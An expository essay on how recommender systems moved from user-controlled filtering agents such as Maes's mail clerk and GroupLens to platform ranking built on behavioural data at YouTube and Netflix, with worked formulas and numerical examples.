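# From user-owned filtering agents to platform ranking, and what the change means for AI assistants

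## What did it mean for a filtering agent to work for its user?

A recommender system is software that predicts which items in a large collection a person will want, and uses the predictions to choose or order what that person sees. The items can be films, songs, news stories, friends' posts or goods for sale. The system needs a profile, the stored record of a person's tastes from which it computes recommendations. Many systems also use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the ratings or behaviour of other people. Each system has an objective, the quantity its designers want the ranking to maximise, such as the rating the person would give, the minutes she spends or the money the operator earns.

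Whoever chooses a system's objective does so on behalf of its principal, the party whose interests its builders meant it to serve. The term comes from the law of agency. An estate agent who works for the seller may be very useful to the buyer, but the seller is still her principal. Similarly, a recommender can please its viewers while its principal is the company that runs it.

In the early 1990s, some researchers hoped that agents would work for the user. They pictured user-owned agents, which are filtering or shopping programs whose profile and goals the user controls and can inspect, move or replace. Most recommendation now happens on platforms, whose operators choose the objective, hold the profiles and earn money from the result.

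### Maes's personal assistant

Pattie Maes, who led research on software agents at MIT's Media Lab, set out the idea in a 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". She objected to direct manipulation, the style of computing in which nothing happens until the user clicks or types. She thought this would have to change if untrained people were to use computers and networks effectively, as quoted in *Agents*, Brandeis University's course notes on the article. In its place she proposed a program modelled on a personal assistant, which works alongside the user and becomes more useful as it learns the user's habits and interests.

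Such an assistant raises two problems, which Maes called competence (how the program acquires the knowledge it needs to help) and trust (how a user can feel comfortable handing work over to it). Existing designs did badly on both. Some asked users to write their own rules, such as rules for sorting mail, so the agent was only as good as its owner's programming. Others came loaded with expert knowledge, which took engineers enormous effort to enter and stayed fixed afterwards, and the user might not know the limits of a program somebody else had written. Maes proposed giving the agent very little knowledge at the start and letting it learn. This could work only where the task was repetitive and the repetition differed from one user to the next.

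A slightly earlier paper, *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993), shows the mechanics most clearly. It describes a mail clerk and a calendar manager that stored each situation they observed together with the action the user took. For mail, a situation was a list of features such as the sender, the people copied in and the keywords in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the program measured its distance from the stored situations, giving more weight to features that had been associated with particular actions. It then predicted whichever action scored best among the closest few situations (five, for instance). If a user almost always moved messages from one mailing list into the same folder, the agent would offer to move them for her.

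The agent learned by watching its user and from her feedback. She could tell it not to repeat an action, or ignore its suggestion and do something else. She could also train it on invented examples. When she made a dummy message with only the sender filled in and dragged it into a folder, the agent stored a pattern that matched every later message from that sender. The 1994 article listed other users' agents as a further source of learning. Maes gave an example in a September 1995 *Scientific American* article, which Ars Electronica's *Intelligent Software* reproduces. A mail agent that meets an unfamiliar kind of message might query other users' agents and find that people usually read mail addressed to them personally before mail addressed to a list.

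Maes and Kozierok built caution into the arithmetic. Alongside each prediction the agent computed a confidence level:

confidence = (1 − (d_same / n_same) / (d_other / n_other)) × (n_total / N)

d_same is the distance to the nearest stored situation in which the user took the predicted action, and d_other is the distance to the nearest in which she did something else. The n terms count how many of the N closest situations lie within a maximum distance, for the predicted action, for other actions, and in total. Suppose N is five and all five situations are within that distance. The user filed the message in four of them, the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and did something else in the fifth, at 0.6. Confidence in filing is then (1 − 0.05/0.6) × 5/5, or about 0.92. A newer agent with only one situation of each kind, at the same distances, makes the same prediction with a confidence of (1 − 0.2/0.6)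 × 2/5, or about 0.27.

The user set two thresholds for each kind of action, which determined what the agent did next. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent made a suggestion. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and logged what it had done, so a careful user could set that threshold very high for anything hard to undo. The agent could also justify a suggestion by pointing to similar past situations.

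The reason for going slowly came partly from a critic, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. He had argued that an agent that was highly sophisticated and autonomous from the first day would leave people feeling that they had lost control and understanding. Maes and Kozierok accepted this and answered that a gradual start gives the user time to form her own picture of how the agent decides. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) were still debating direct manipulation versus agents at two conferences four years later.

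### How personal were the personal agents?

An agent that learns only from its owner can file her mail, but it is little help in choosing music she has never heard. To recommend unfamiliar things, designers combined many people's opinions. *GroupLens*, a system for Usenet's public discussion groups, let readers rate articles and sent the ratings to central servers. The servers predicted how each reader would score an unread article, on the assumption that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. The reader's news software then displayed the prediction.

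Researchers were already using implicit feedback, behaviour read as a sign of preference, when the agent was still supposed to belong to its user. The mail clerk learned a great deal by watching its user and only partly from stated judgements. Maes's news-reading agents also inferred interests from what a person read, though they could also ask for a judgement. The later history is therefore not a fall from agents that people owned and told what they liked to companies that watched people instead.

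User ownership was also uneven. In 1995 MIT News, in *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, reported Maes's distinction between a "user bot", which knows one person's preferences and acts for her, and a "task bot", which does general work for everyone on a network. Her group's music recommender, HOMR, and its web-page recommender, Webhound, fit neither category neatly. Both were services that people reached over the Web. A new user filled in a survey, the software compared her profile with everyone else's to find her "nearest neighbors", and the recommendations improved as more people joined. The recommendations depended on pooled profiles, and whoever ran the service held those profiles. Firefly, the company Maes helped found to sell the technique, ran a restaurant site on the same principle. User ownership was therefore partly an aspiration, most realistic for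 tasks like mail, where an agent could learn enough from one person's habits.

### Four tests of whom a system serves

Calling an agent "personal" therefore tells us little about whether it works for its user. It is more useful to ask who holds the user's profile, who sets the agent's objective, who pays, and who can inspect or replace the system.

A filtering system could serve its user well in some respects and poorly in others. GroupLens kept its ratings on servers, which seems to have given readers less control over their profiles. But readers could enter ratings under pseudonyms without making the predictions any worse, and the architecture was open, so anyone could write a rival server or news reader that worked with the existing parts. A dissatisfied user could in principle switch to one of these without anyone having to rebuild the whole system.

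One of Maes's experiments is a clear case of users controlling an agent's objective. The *Scientific American* article describes a population of article-finding agents that her group bred by artificial evolution. The owners' ratings determined which agents were fittest, and each generation matched its owner's interests better than the last. In *The Social Life of Information* (2000), Brown and Duguid describe agents on the sites of Amazon and the music seller CDNow. These agents tracked each customer's purchases and again used collaborative filtering to compile a personal list of suggestions, but the shop decided what the list was for.

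Brown and Duguid also show why payment matters. Customers read the book recommendations and endorsements on Amazon's site much as they would a bookseller's personal tips, until it came out that publishers had paid for some of them. Amazon then promised to label the paid ones. Payment is weaker evidence than the other three, since a service funded by advertising may still rank honestly and one that charges its users may not. But knowing who pays helps identify where pressure on the objective is likely to come from.

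Inspection lets a user check the rest. Some customers complained that Amazon's search tool for out-of-print books, which promised the lowest price, often recommended a more expensive copy. Brown and Duguid ask whether such an agent is inept or corrupt, and whether the customer can tell the difference. She can't tell without some view of how the agent works.

### Same predictions, different rankings

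A numerical example shows how much the choice of item depends on the objective. Suppose a system has three items and room for one at the top of a user's page. It has predicted how she would rate each item out of five, how likely she is to open it and how long she would then spend on it. The operator earns a few cents each time she opens one. The last two columns show the chance of opening multiplied by the minutes and by the cents, respectively.

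| Item | Predicted rating | Chance of opening | Minutes if opened | Cents per opening | Expected minutes | Expected cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 10% | 50 | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.8 | 30% | 30 | 1 | 9 | 0.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 20% | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |

Ranking by predicted rating puts A first, and ranking by expected minutes puts B first. Ranking by expected revenue puts C first and exactly reverses the rating order. All three rankings use the same profile and the same predictions, so a better prediction algorithm would not remove the differences between them.

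An A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results, would not settle the question either. If each item were shown to 1,000 people like this user, item B would win on time, with 9,000 minutes against 5,000 for A and 4,000 for C. Item C would win on money, with $10 against $3 for B and $2 for A. The experiment may measure both well, but somebody still has to decide which of them counts.

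Taking into account what the user is likely to open may serve her as well as the company. If she has half an hour to spare, she may be better off with B, which she has a fair chance of opening, than with A, which she would rate highly but probably won't open. Ranking by revenue more clearly serves the company, because the amount the operator earns per opening carries no information about what she wants.

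### Lanier's objection and Maes's reply

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, best known for his work on virtual reality, predicted in his mid-1990s essay *Agents of Alienation* that once people saw the world through agents, "advertising will transform into the art of controlling agents", whether by bribery, hacking or anything else that worked. In *My Problem with Agents*, written for *Wired*, he described a softer method. Advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies", learn how agents choose, and design their wares to attract them, as flowers attract bees. Ordinary people, who lacked that knowledge, would attract no agents and go unseen.

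Advertising was one of his practical complaints, but he was angrier about what he thought agents would do to people. He thought people would simplify themselves, without noticing, to fit the software's categories, and would then credit the software with understanding them. He would be satisfied if users could see and edit the profile, though he added that such a program would no longer count as an agent, because the user would have taken back responsibility for what it did. The mail clerk had adjustable thresholds and gave explanations from past cases, so it was perhaps closer to meeting his condition than the heated argument suggests.

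Maes debated Lanier on the website HotWired, and she addressed the commercial worry in an interview with Edge, an online magazine. The interviewer said that corporations, not the Media Lab, would bring agents to the public, so people would end up with a search engine's or a bookseller's agent. Maes replied that the information an agent holds about you must be "yours and only yours", and that you decide who gets access to it. She didn't think this was naive, and pointed to an open profiling standard that Firefly and Netscape had proposed and Microsoft had since joined. The browser would store the profile, each site would have to state what information it was requesting, and users could refuse or trade the information for something they valued.

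She did concede a different danger, that an agent selecting the news would show its reader a narrower and narrower range of articles. Her remedy was to have the agent highlight articles in the full newspaper without removing any.

The profiling standard is a serious answer to the fear of surveillance. It answers Lanier's objection less well, because a counter-agent agency does not need to see anyone's profile. The mail clerk gave weight to words in the subject line, so a sender could work out which words tended to get messages read and use them without access to any profile. The standard also does not settle what a bookseller's software does with the tastes a customer agrees to share. The software could rank books by her predicted rating or by the shop's expected revenue, and nothing in the standard as Maes described it would let her find out which.

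## Why did recommenders replace ratings with records of behaviour?

A bookseller that wants to rank books by each customer's predicted rating needs some ratings to start from, and many customers never give any. Researchers call a star rating or a thumb explicit feedback, because the person states a judgement on purpose. Implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and viewing time, accumulates even when people don't give opinions. Designers first used behaviour to estimate the ratings people hadn't given. Later they began predicting the behaviour itself. This was a bigger change, but it is easy to miss because both approaches can use the same data.

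### The shortage of ratings

In the public trial of *GroupLens*, the Usenet recommender, ratings were scarce even though the participants had volunteered. For seven weeks from February 1996, 250 people used modified news readers that let them rate an article from 1 to 5 with at most one extra keystroke. They entered 47,569 ratings, about 190 each, but in busy newsgroups they rated as few as 1 to 2 per cent of the articles. More than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks. Readers skipped most articles, as the system was meant to help them do, but they also didn't rate many of the articles they read. Informal comments suggested that they preferred not to think about which number to give.

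A shortage of ratings especially hurts collaborative filtering, which can compare two people only on items both have rated. New GroupLens users also had to rate several articles before they got any predictions, and many gave up before then. In *CURIOUS BROWSERS*, a set of slides about a web browser that logged users' actions, Brown and Claypool added that rating can interrupt reading and that people may tire of it.

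The ratings that users do give are a skewed sample. The GroupLens users had volunteered after seeing an announcement or the project's web page, and they read and rated articles with high predictions more often than articles with low ones. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*, a September 2009 blog post, charted how many videos received each star rating, and the overwhelming majority had five. The AppsLab's *What's the Best Way to Collect Ratings?* (2009), a blog post about the chart, described one star as a very distant second and the use of two, three or four stars as negligible.

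YouTube explained that people rated videos they thought were great and were indifferent to the rest, so the stars worked as a seal of approval. The company asked whether a thumbs up or down would work better, a question Netflix would also face. One commenter on YouTube's post thought ratings had been great when there was a Top Rated list that mattered, so perhaps some of the indifference arose because rating no longer achieved much. The post counted videos and gave no percentages, so we can't tell what share of individual ratings were five stars. Still, if nearly every video has the same score, the score doesn't help much in ranking them.

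### Reading time as a stand-in

Morita and Shinoda (1994), in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*, complained that filtering relied heavily on users to actively describe their interests, and proposed observing reading time instead. A later paper, *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, describes their test, in which eight people read Usenet messages over six weeks. It also credits an earlier system, InfoScope, with using other signs of interest, such as whether a reader saved a message, deleted it or posted a reply.

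Morita and Shinoda studied only eight people, but the GroupLens researchers found the same pattern in a larger study: readers spent longer on articles they rated highly, regardless of the articles' length. In what the researchers described as initial studies, predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings, and reading time gave them far more data.

Other kinds of behaviour were less dependable. *Implicit Interest Indicators* (Claypool, Le and colleagues, 2001) compared people's actions on web pages with their stated interest. Time on the page and the amount of scrolling each correlated strongly with stated interest, as did the two combined, but mouse clicks did not predict it. *Curiouser browser*, an undergraduate follow-up that was not peer reviewed, found that the number of clicks on a page strongly predicted ratings. The findings on time have been more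 consistent. *Implicit Indicators for Interesting Web Pages* found that time on a page was related to interest whether or not the person was looking at the screen, possibly because people leave interesting pages open.

These studies made behaviour a defensible substitute for ratings because they checked it against what people said they liked.

### Turning viewing into numbers

When ratings are available, a common method gives each user u a list of numbers x_u and each item i a list y_i. The numbers stand for tastes and traits that nobody has to name. The predicted rating is the inner product x_u · y_i, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. Training searches for the numbers that minimise

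Σ over known ratings of (r_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ(‖x_u‖² + ‖y_i‖²)

Here r_ui is the rating the user gave. If she gave a film four stars and the model predicts 3.5, the film adds 0.25 to the total. Films she hasn't rated add nothing. The λ term penalises large numbers, which helps keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data.

A recommender that uses star ratings can ignore the items a person hasn't rated, because people can give low ratings as well as high ones. A viewing record has no low scores, only the shows a person watched, so a model trained on those alone would have no examples of anything else. Hu, Koren and Volinsky faced this problem in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), when they built a recommender for a television service and could not ask viewers for ratings.

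Their solution was to turn each observation into two numbers. They let r stand for how many times a viewer had watched a show, so that 0.7 means she watched 70 per cent of it once. Her preference, p, is 1 if r is above zero and 0 if it is zero. The confidence in that preference is c = 1 + αr, and they found that α = 40 worked well. Training then covers every pair of viewer and show, including all the shows she never watched:

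Σ over all pairs of c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ(Σ‖x_u‖² + Σ‖y_i‖²)

In a simplified example, a viewer has watched a cookery series twice, a tenth of a thriller, and none of a baking contest. To keep the sums short, the model has a single number for each show, roughly how much it is about food, and the example leaves out the λ term.

| Show | Times watched (r) | Preference (p) | Confidence (c) | Show's number (y) | Predicted preference |
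|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery series | 2 | 1 | 81 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Thriller | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Baking contest | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

With the shows' numbers fixed, the best value for the viewer's number is the sum of c × p × y divided by the sum of c × y², which is 82 / 82.01, or almost exactly 1. Multiplying it by each show's number gives the last column. The baking contest scores 0.90 even though its recorded preference is 0, because that zero has a confidence of 1 and so has little effect compared with the cookery series, which has a confidence of 81. If every show had the same confidence, the viewer's number would be 0.65 and the contest would score 0.58. The full method solves for the viewers with the shows fixed, then for the shows with the viewers fixed, and repeats this about ten times.

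Confidence is different from liking. A favourite film that a viewer watches once gets a confidence of 41, while a series she quite likes and watches every week for four weeks gets 161. Hu and colleagues noted this difference, so they kept preference and confidence separate.

They tested the method on about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes, using four weeks of viewing to predict the next week's. Because some recorders had logged the same programme hundreds of times, they used a logarithm of r for this test. They removed shows each viewer had already watched, since those were easy to guess, and measured how far down the viewer's ranked list they had placed the shows she went on to watch. A random list would put those shows halfway down on average, at 50 per cent. Ranking by popularity put them at 16.46 per cent, a method based on similar shows at 10.74, and the new method at 8.35.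 Much of the improvement came from separating preference from confidence. With 100 numbers per viewer, the result was 13.40 per cent for a model of the raw counts, 10.49 for a model of preferences alone, and 8.56 for the full method.

These tests used records of viewing both to make predictions and to judge them. Hu and colleagues recognised this limitation, writing that a recommender's purpose is to lead people to things they would not otherwise have found, not to predict their future behaviour. They doubted that anyone could evaluate how well a recommender did this without studying and surveying users in depth.

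### Learning from pairs

Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) objected in *BPR* to training a model to output 0 for every item a person hasn't chosen, because those are the items the system must later rank. A model that fit the training data perfectly would score them all 0 and could not rank them. Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking, learns from pairs of items. If a customer bought item i but not item j, the method assumes that she prefers i to j. It assumes nothing about her preference between two items she bought, or between two she didn't.

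Each item gets a score s for each user, and the model's probability that user u prefers i to j is σ(s_ui − s_uj), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training looks for the parameters Θ that maximise

Σ over pairs of ln σ(s_ui − s_uj) − λ‖Θ‖²

If the item she bought scores 1.5 and the other scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and training would adjust them more strongly, because each adjustment is proportional to one minus the probability. Going through every pair would take too long, so the algorithm randomly draws combinations of a user, a chosen item and an unchosen item.

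One of the two tests used purchases from an online shop, and the other used Netflix star ratings. Rendle and colleagues deleted the scores from the Netflix data and kept only the record of which films each person had rated. Their method then had to predict which films a person would rate, whether or not the person liked them. It did about as well with 8 numbers per user as a weighted method of Hu's kind did with 128. This is good evidence that the training criterion can matter as much as the model, but with the scores deleted, the test could not show whether people liked the films ranked highest.

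### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a system in which one neural network picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos and another ranks them. YouTube already collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and ran surveys, but its engineers trained the candidate network on watches, counting a completed video as a positive example. They did this because there was orders of magnitude more viewing data than explicit feedback, and it covered obscure videos for which explicit feedback was extremely sparse (paper text reproduced in LearnKu's *DNN for YouTube Recommendations*).

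The engineers chose to have the ranking network predict watch time. The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of their paper, quotes their explanation that ranking by click-through rate often promotes "deceptive videos that the user does not complete".

The method is a variation on logistic regression, which normally estimates the odds of a click, or the number of times people clicked on a video divided by the number of times they saw it and didn't click. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a technical blog post, gives the weights in YouTube's version. A clicked example is weighted in proportion to how long the person watched, and an unclicked example has a weight of 1.

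Suppose the site shows two videos 100 times each. Twenty people click on one with a misleading title and watch it for an average of one minute, while ten click on a documentary and watch for an average of five. Ranking by clicks would put the misleading video first. But its weighted odds, the total minutes watched divided by the number of times people didn't click, are 20/80, or 0.25, compared with 50/90, or 0.56, for the documentary. Those figures are close to the average minutes watched per display, 0.2 and 0.5, and the match improves as clicks become rarer.

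The change must have helped viewers who were tired of misleading titles. But watch time is biased towards longer videos. A rambling half-hour video that a viewer gives up on after ten minutes adds more watch time than a three-minute video that completely answers the viewer's question.

The engineers wrote that they rarely obtained the "ground truth" about user satisfaction and modelled noisy implicit signals instead. They relied on A/B tests to decide whether a change had worked, tracking click-through rate, watch time and many other measures of engagement. They therefore used behaviour as the training data, the target and the final test.

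In the engineers' experiments, the candidate network averaged up to 50 recent watches and 50 recent searches for each person, which discarded their order. Industrial recommenders of 2025 and 2026 train on much longer sequences of actions. A longer sequence can help separate a lasting interest from a passing one, but it still records what the person did with the things she came across.

### What the record leaves out

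The most obvious thing missing from records of behaviour is dislike. Hu and colleagues pointed out that someone who didn't watch a show may have disliked it, never heard of it, or been out. What people did do is also ambiguous. A purchase may be a gift or something the buyer regrets, and a television may be playing to someone who is asleep. To allow for sleeping viewers, the television recommender halved the weight of the third show in a row on the same channel and cut the fifth almost to nothing. It could do less about households where several people shared a set. Hu and colleagues suspected this was why long viewing histories did not improve its predictions much.

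Records of behaviour also don't capture interest in things a person never saw. An item that a site rarely shows gets few clicks, however much people would have liked it. Researchers call this distortion exposure bias. Suppose a site shows video A to 1,000 people and an equally appealing video B to ten others, and one in ten people in each group watches. A gets 100 watches and B gets one. Pairwise learning then counts 100 people who prefer A to B and one who prefers B to A, though nobody saw both. If the site uses the result to decide what to show next, the gap widens.

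YouTube's engineers partly corrected for this by training on all watches, including those on other websites, not just those that came from recommendations. They wrote that new videos would otherwise have had great difficulty surfacing. They also took the same number of training examples from each user to keep a small group of very active viewers from dominating. Neither measure helps much with a video that hardly anyone has seen anywhere.

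Ratings are also an imperfect measure of what people like. People use the scale differently, so a four from a generous rater may mean less than a three from a harsh one, and recommenders commonly correct for each person's average. Ratings also depend on exposure, because people don't rate films they haven't heard of. Seeing a predicted rating could also influence the rating a person then gives. The GroupLens researchers checked for this by repeating their analysis on users who had not seen predictions before rating, and got the same results.

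Unlike a record of behaviour, a rating lets a person say that she watched something to the end and wishes she hadn't. Behaviour and ratings go wrong in different ways, so a designer who cares about the user's judgement has good reason to collect both, using behaviour for coverage and ratings as a check. It is harder to establish whether behaviour reveals what people want than whether it predicts their ratings.

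### The same record in different hands

Like Maes's mail clerk, other agents of the 1990s learned from behaviour without a platform. In 1995 Henry Lieberman, a researcher at MIT's Media Lab, presented Letizia, an agent that helped people browse the Web. It inferred a person's interests from the pages she visited, without requiring her to rate anything, and explored links ahead of her to find more pages she might like.

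Replacing ratings with records of behaviour does not by itself change whom a recommender serves. That depends more on who collects the records and what they use them to maximise. An agent on a user's own computer could use the time she spends on each article to predict which articles she would rate highly, while a video site could use the same kind of record to predict what will keep her watching.

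Some systems fall in between, such as GroupLens, which had central servers and an open design. One user in Poland with a very slow connection wrote his own proxy server to fetch ratings and predictions each evening. The project planned to make full use of reading time in its second trial. A profile made from behaviour can also be transparent. Hu and colleagues showed how to trace a recommendation back to the shows that contributed most to it. In three examples from one viewer, the top five past shows accounted for 35 to 40 per cent of each recommendation. An operator could show viewers that list, or let them remove shows that played while they were asleep.

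Still, using records of behaviour makes it easier for a system to drift from what its user wants. A person knows when she is giving a rating and can stop, but simply using a service leaves a record of her behaviour with the operator, who can pool it with everyone else's. The system's objective can also shift more easily. A company that collects star ratings but wants to maximise viewing has to measure something else, whereas a site that ranks by watch time and earns its money from advertising already ranks by a quantity its income depends on.

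## Why did Netflix move away from predicting star ratings?

For years Netflix's recommender tried to predict how many stars each member would give a film. By 2015 the company was choosing between algorithms according to how much members watched and whether they kept paying. Netflix made this change while it made its money from subscriptions, so its history is a good test of the idea that advertising caused recommenders to move away from people's stated judgements.

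### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to any team that could predict its members' ratings 10 per cent more accurately than Cinematch, its own system. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 members had given to 17,770 films. They had to predict another 2.8 million that Netflix had held back.

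Netflix measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where a lower number is better:

RMSE = √( Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² / number of ratings )

Suppose a system predicts 3.5, 4, 2.5 and 4.5 stars for four films, and the member gives them 4, 4, 1 and 5. The errors are 0.5, 0, 1.5 and 0.5, and their squares add up to 2.75. Dividing by four gives 0.69, and the square root of that is 0.83. The 1.5-star error contributes 2.25 of the 2.75, because squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

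Predicting each film's average rating gave an RMSE of about 1.05, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the contest, and the winner had to reach 0.8572, which is 10% lower. As a contestant explained in Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, teams could upload predictions once a day and see their score on half of the held-back ratings. Only Netflix knew their scores on the other half, which decided the prize, so nobody could win by adjusting predictions to the feedback.

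BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, won with an RMSE of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 per cent. It submitted its winning entry 24 minutes before the contest closed (Netflix, 2009), and a rival matched the score but submitted later. Almost three years of work had reduced the error by less than a tenth of a star. Part of the difficulty was that people's ratings vary naturally, as Amatriain (2013) noted in *Big & Personal*, an insider's account of Netflix's methods. This variation limits how accurate any forecast can be, and the limit was fairly close to the Prize's target.

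In 2007 a team won an interim prize in Netflix's competition with a combination of 107 algorithms, and Netflix adopted the best two. These were matrix factorisation, which describes each person and each film by a list of numbers, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, which is a kind of neural network. Together they had an RMSE of 0.88, which achieved about three-quarters of the improvement Netflix had asked for. Netflix's engineers had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million, and both were still in use in 2013. The final winning entry blended hundreds of models. Netflix tried some of the new methods in that entry and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

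A lower error also does not guarantee a better list. Suppose a member would give one film five stars and another four. A system that predicts 4.4 and 4.5 has an RMSE of 0.55 but puts the films in the wrong order. A system that predicts 4 and 3 puts the films in the right order, even though its RMSE is 1.

On the day it awarded the Prize, Netflix announced a second one, for predicting the tastes of members who rarely or never rated anything. Contestants would use data on members' behaviour and details such as age, gender and postcode. But two researchers at the University of Texas at Austin had already identified some of the people in the first, supposedly anonymous, set of ratings. Netflix cancelled the second contest in 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. Netflix now states on its help page that its recommender does not use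 age or gender.

### From posted discs to streaming

Members who rented DVDs chose films days before watching them, and exchanging a bad one took more than a day. They had good reason to choose carefully, so a prediction of how much they would like a film was useful. Netflix could not see what happened after a disc arrived. According to *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched the film.

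Streaming, which Netflix launched in 2007, made a bad choice matter less, because a member could abandon a film after ten minutes and start another. Netflix could now record what members played, when, on which device and how intensively. It also logged the recommendations it had shown them that they did not play, which helped it distinguish films they had passed over from films they had never come across.

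In 2017 Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice-president of product, told reporters that members gave prestige documentaries high ratings and marked down popular romantic comedies and action films (The Fader, *Netflix Has Scrapped Its Star Ratings System*, 2017). The company's analysts had found little correlation between what people rated highly and what they ended up watching (The Washington Times, 2017). Yellin concluded that "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important".

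I would not infer from this that the ratings were insincere.

A person may think a documentary about a famine is the best thing on the service and still want to watch a comedy after work.

Amatriain's simplest example of a ranking formula shows how the rating forecast could lose its central place:

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

An algorithm learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from past examples, and the constant b does not affect the order. Suppose the documentary has a popularity of 0.1 and a predicted rating of 4.6, while the comedy has 0.6 and 3.6. With both weights at 1 and b at 0, the documentary scores 4.7 and ranks above the comedy, which scores 4.2. If training on what members played raises w₁ to 4, the comedy ranks first with 6.0 to the documentary's 5.0, although neither predicted rating has changed.

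### The homepage in 2015

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a homepage of about 40 rows, with up to 75 videos in each. The page had to work quickly, because a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles.

Different algorithms filled different rows. One ordered the whole catalogue for each member and supplied the genre rows, so two people could see completely different films under "Suspenseful Movies". A separate ranker chose the Top Picks, and Netflix judged it only on the first few titles. Another detected short-lived trends, such as interest in romantic films around Valentine's Day. The Continue Watching row used an algorithm that estimated whether a member meant to resume a programme or had given up on it, based partly on where they stopped watching.

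Another algorithm assembled the page from tens of thousands of possible rows. Before 2015, every member's page had followed the same template. The new method chose rows for diversity as well as relevance, because moods change and several people may share an account. The predicted star rating remained as one of the facts the page might display about a title, along with its cast and awards.

Netflix has continued to change its recommendation system. In March 2025 it published a post about a foundation model for recommendation, a large general model that a company can adapt to many tasks. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper on generating the whole homepage end to end.

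### Hours watched and subscriptions kept

In 2015 Netflix chose between versions of its algorithms with A/B tests that usually lasted two to six months. It mainly wanted to improve retention, the share of members still subscribed after a given time, but retention hardly changed. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that if half the members in a test stay, each group needs about 2 million people to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Even with groups that large, chance alone would commonly produce a difference of about 0.05 points.

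Netflix therefore also measured viewing time, which was easier to change and had historically risen along with retention. If a test showed better retention without more viewing, the company tended to attribute the result to chance and rerun the test, and the gain usually didn't recur. This was a sensible guard against false alarms, but it could make Netflix slow to recognise an algorithm that kept members happier while they watched less.

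Gomez-Uribe and Hunt knew that viewing time was a crude measure because it gave far too much credit to long series. They wanted measures that tracked retention more closely. Justin Basilico, who directed research and engineering at Netflix, made the general point on the recommender podcast Recsperts that recommendations "can only be as good as the metric that you're measuring it on".

Netflix estimated that its recommender influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people streamed, and thought that personalisation and recommendations together saved it more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations. The 80 per cent is all viewing that did not come from search, so it does not measure how much less members would have watched without the recommender.

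### From stars to thumbs

Netflix still wanted members to state their opinions. In 2016 it tested thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on hundreds of thousands of users. Samuelson (2017) reported in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* that these users gave three times as many ratings as people did with stars. Netflix replaced stars with thumbs for its 94 million subscribers in April 2017. Liedtke (2017) attributed the change to Netflix's dissatisfaction with the amount of feedback it was getting.

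In Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, director of product innovation Cameron Johnson explained that the stars had confused people. Shopping and restaurant sites use stars to show the average of everyone's reviews, but Netflix used them to show a personal prediction. Netflix replaced the stars with a percentage match calculated from each member's viewing habits and behaviour. Members did gain one direct control, a thumbs-down that removed a title from their homepage.

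The test showed that people would use thumbs more often than stars, but not that recommendations improved. A single thumbs-up also didn't distinguish a film someone liked from one she loved. Netflix had been less short of ratings than the Usenet recommender GroupLens. Variety reported that Netflix had at one point held over 10 billion star ratings, and that more than half of its members had rated over 50 titles. A shortage of ratings may explain why Netflix replaced stars with thumbs, but it is a weaker explanation for why it ranked titles by members' behaviour.

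### How much would simpler recommenders lose?

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated what a decade of newer methods had added. They used the viewing of about 2 million American members over 35 days in early 2025. Their model gives each title a match score for each member and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The chance that she watches a given title that day is:

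exp(match + bonus) / (1 + Σ over all titles of exp(match + bonus))

The 1 stands for watching nothing. Suppose there are only two titles, with match scores of −2 and −3, and a recommendation adds 1 to a title's score. With no recommendation, the chance that she watches something is 16 per cent. Recommending the better match raises it to 29 per cent, while recommending the other raises it to only 21 per cent.

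Zielnicki and colleagues then simulated simpler recommenders. Random suggestions would reduce engagement by 16 per cent, suggesting the most popular titles to everyone by 12 per cent, and matrix factorisation, the technique at the centre of the Prize, by 4 per cent. Popularity and matrix factorisation would also concentrate viewing on far fewer titles. To check the model, the researchers compared its predictions with the results of an experiment that showed groups of about a million members some kinds of title more often and others less often. The predictions of what members would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch.

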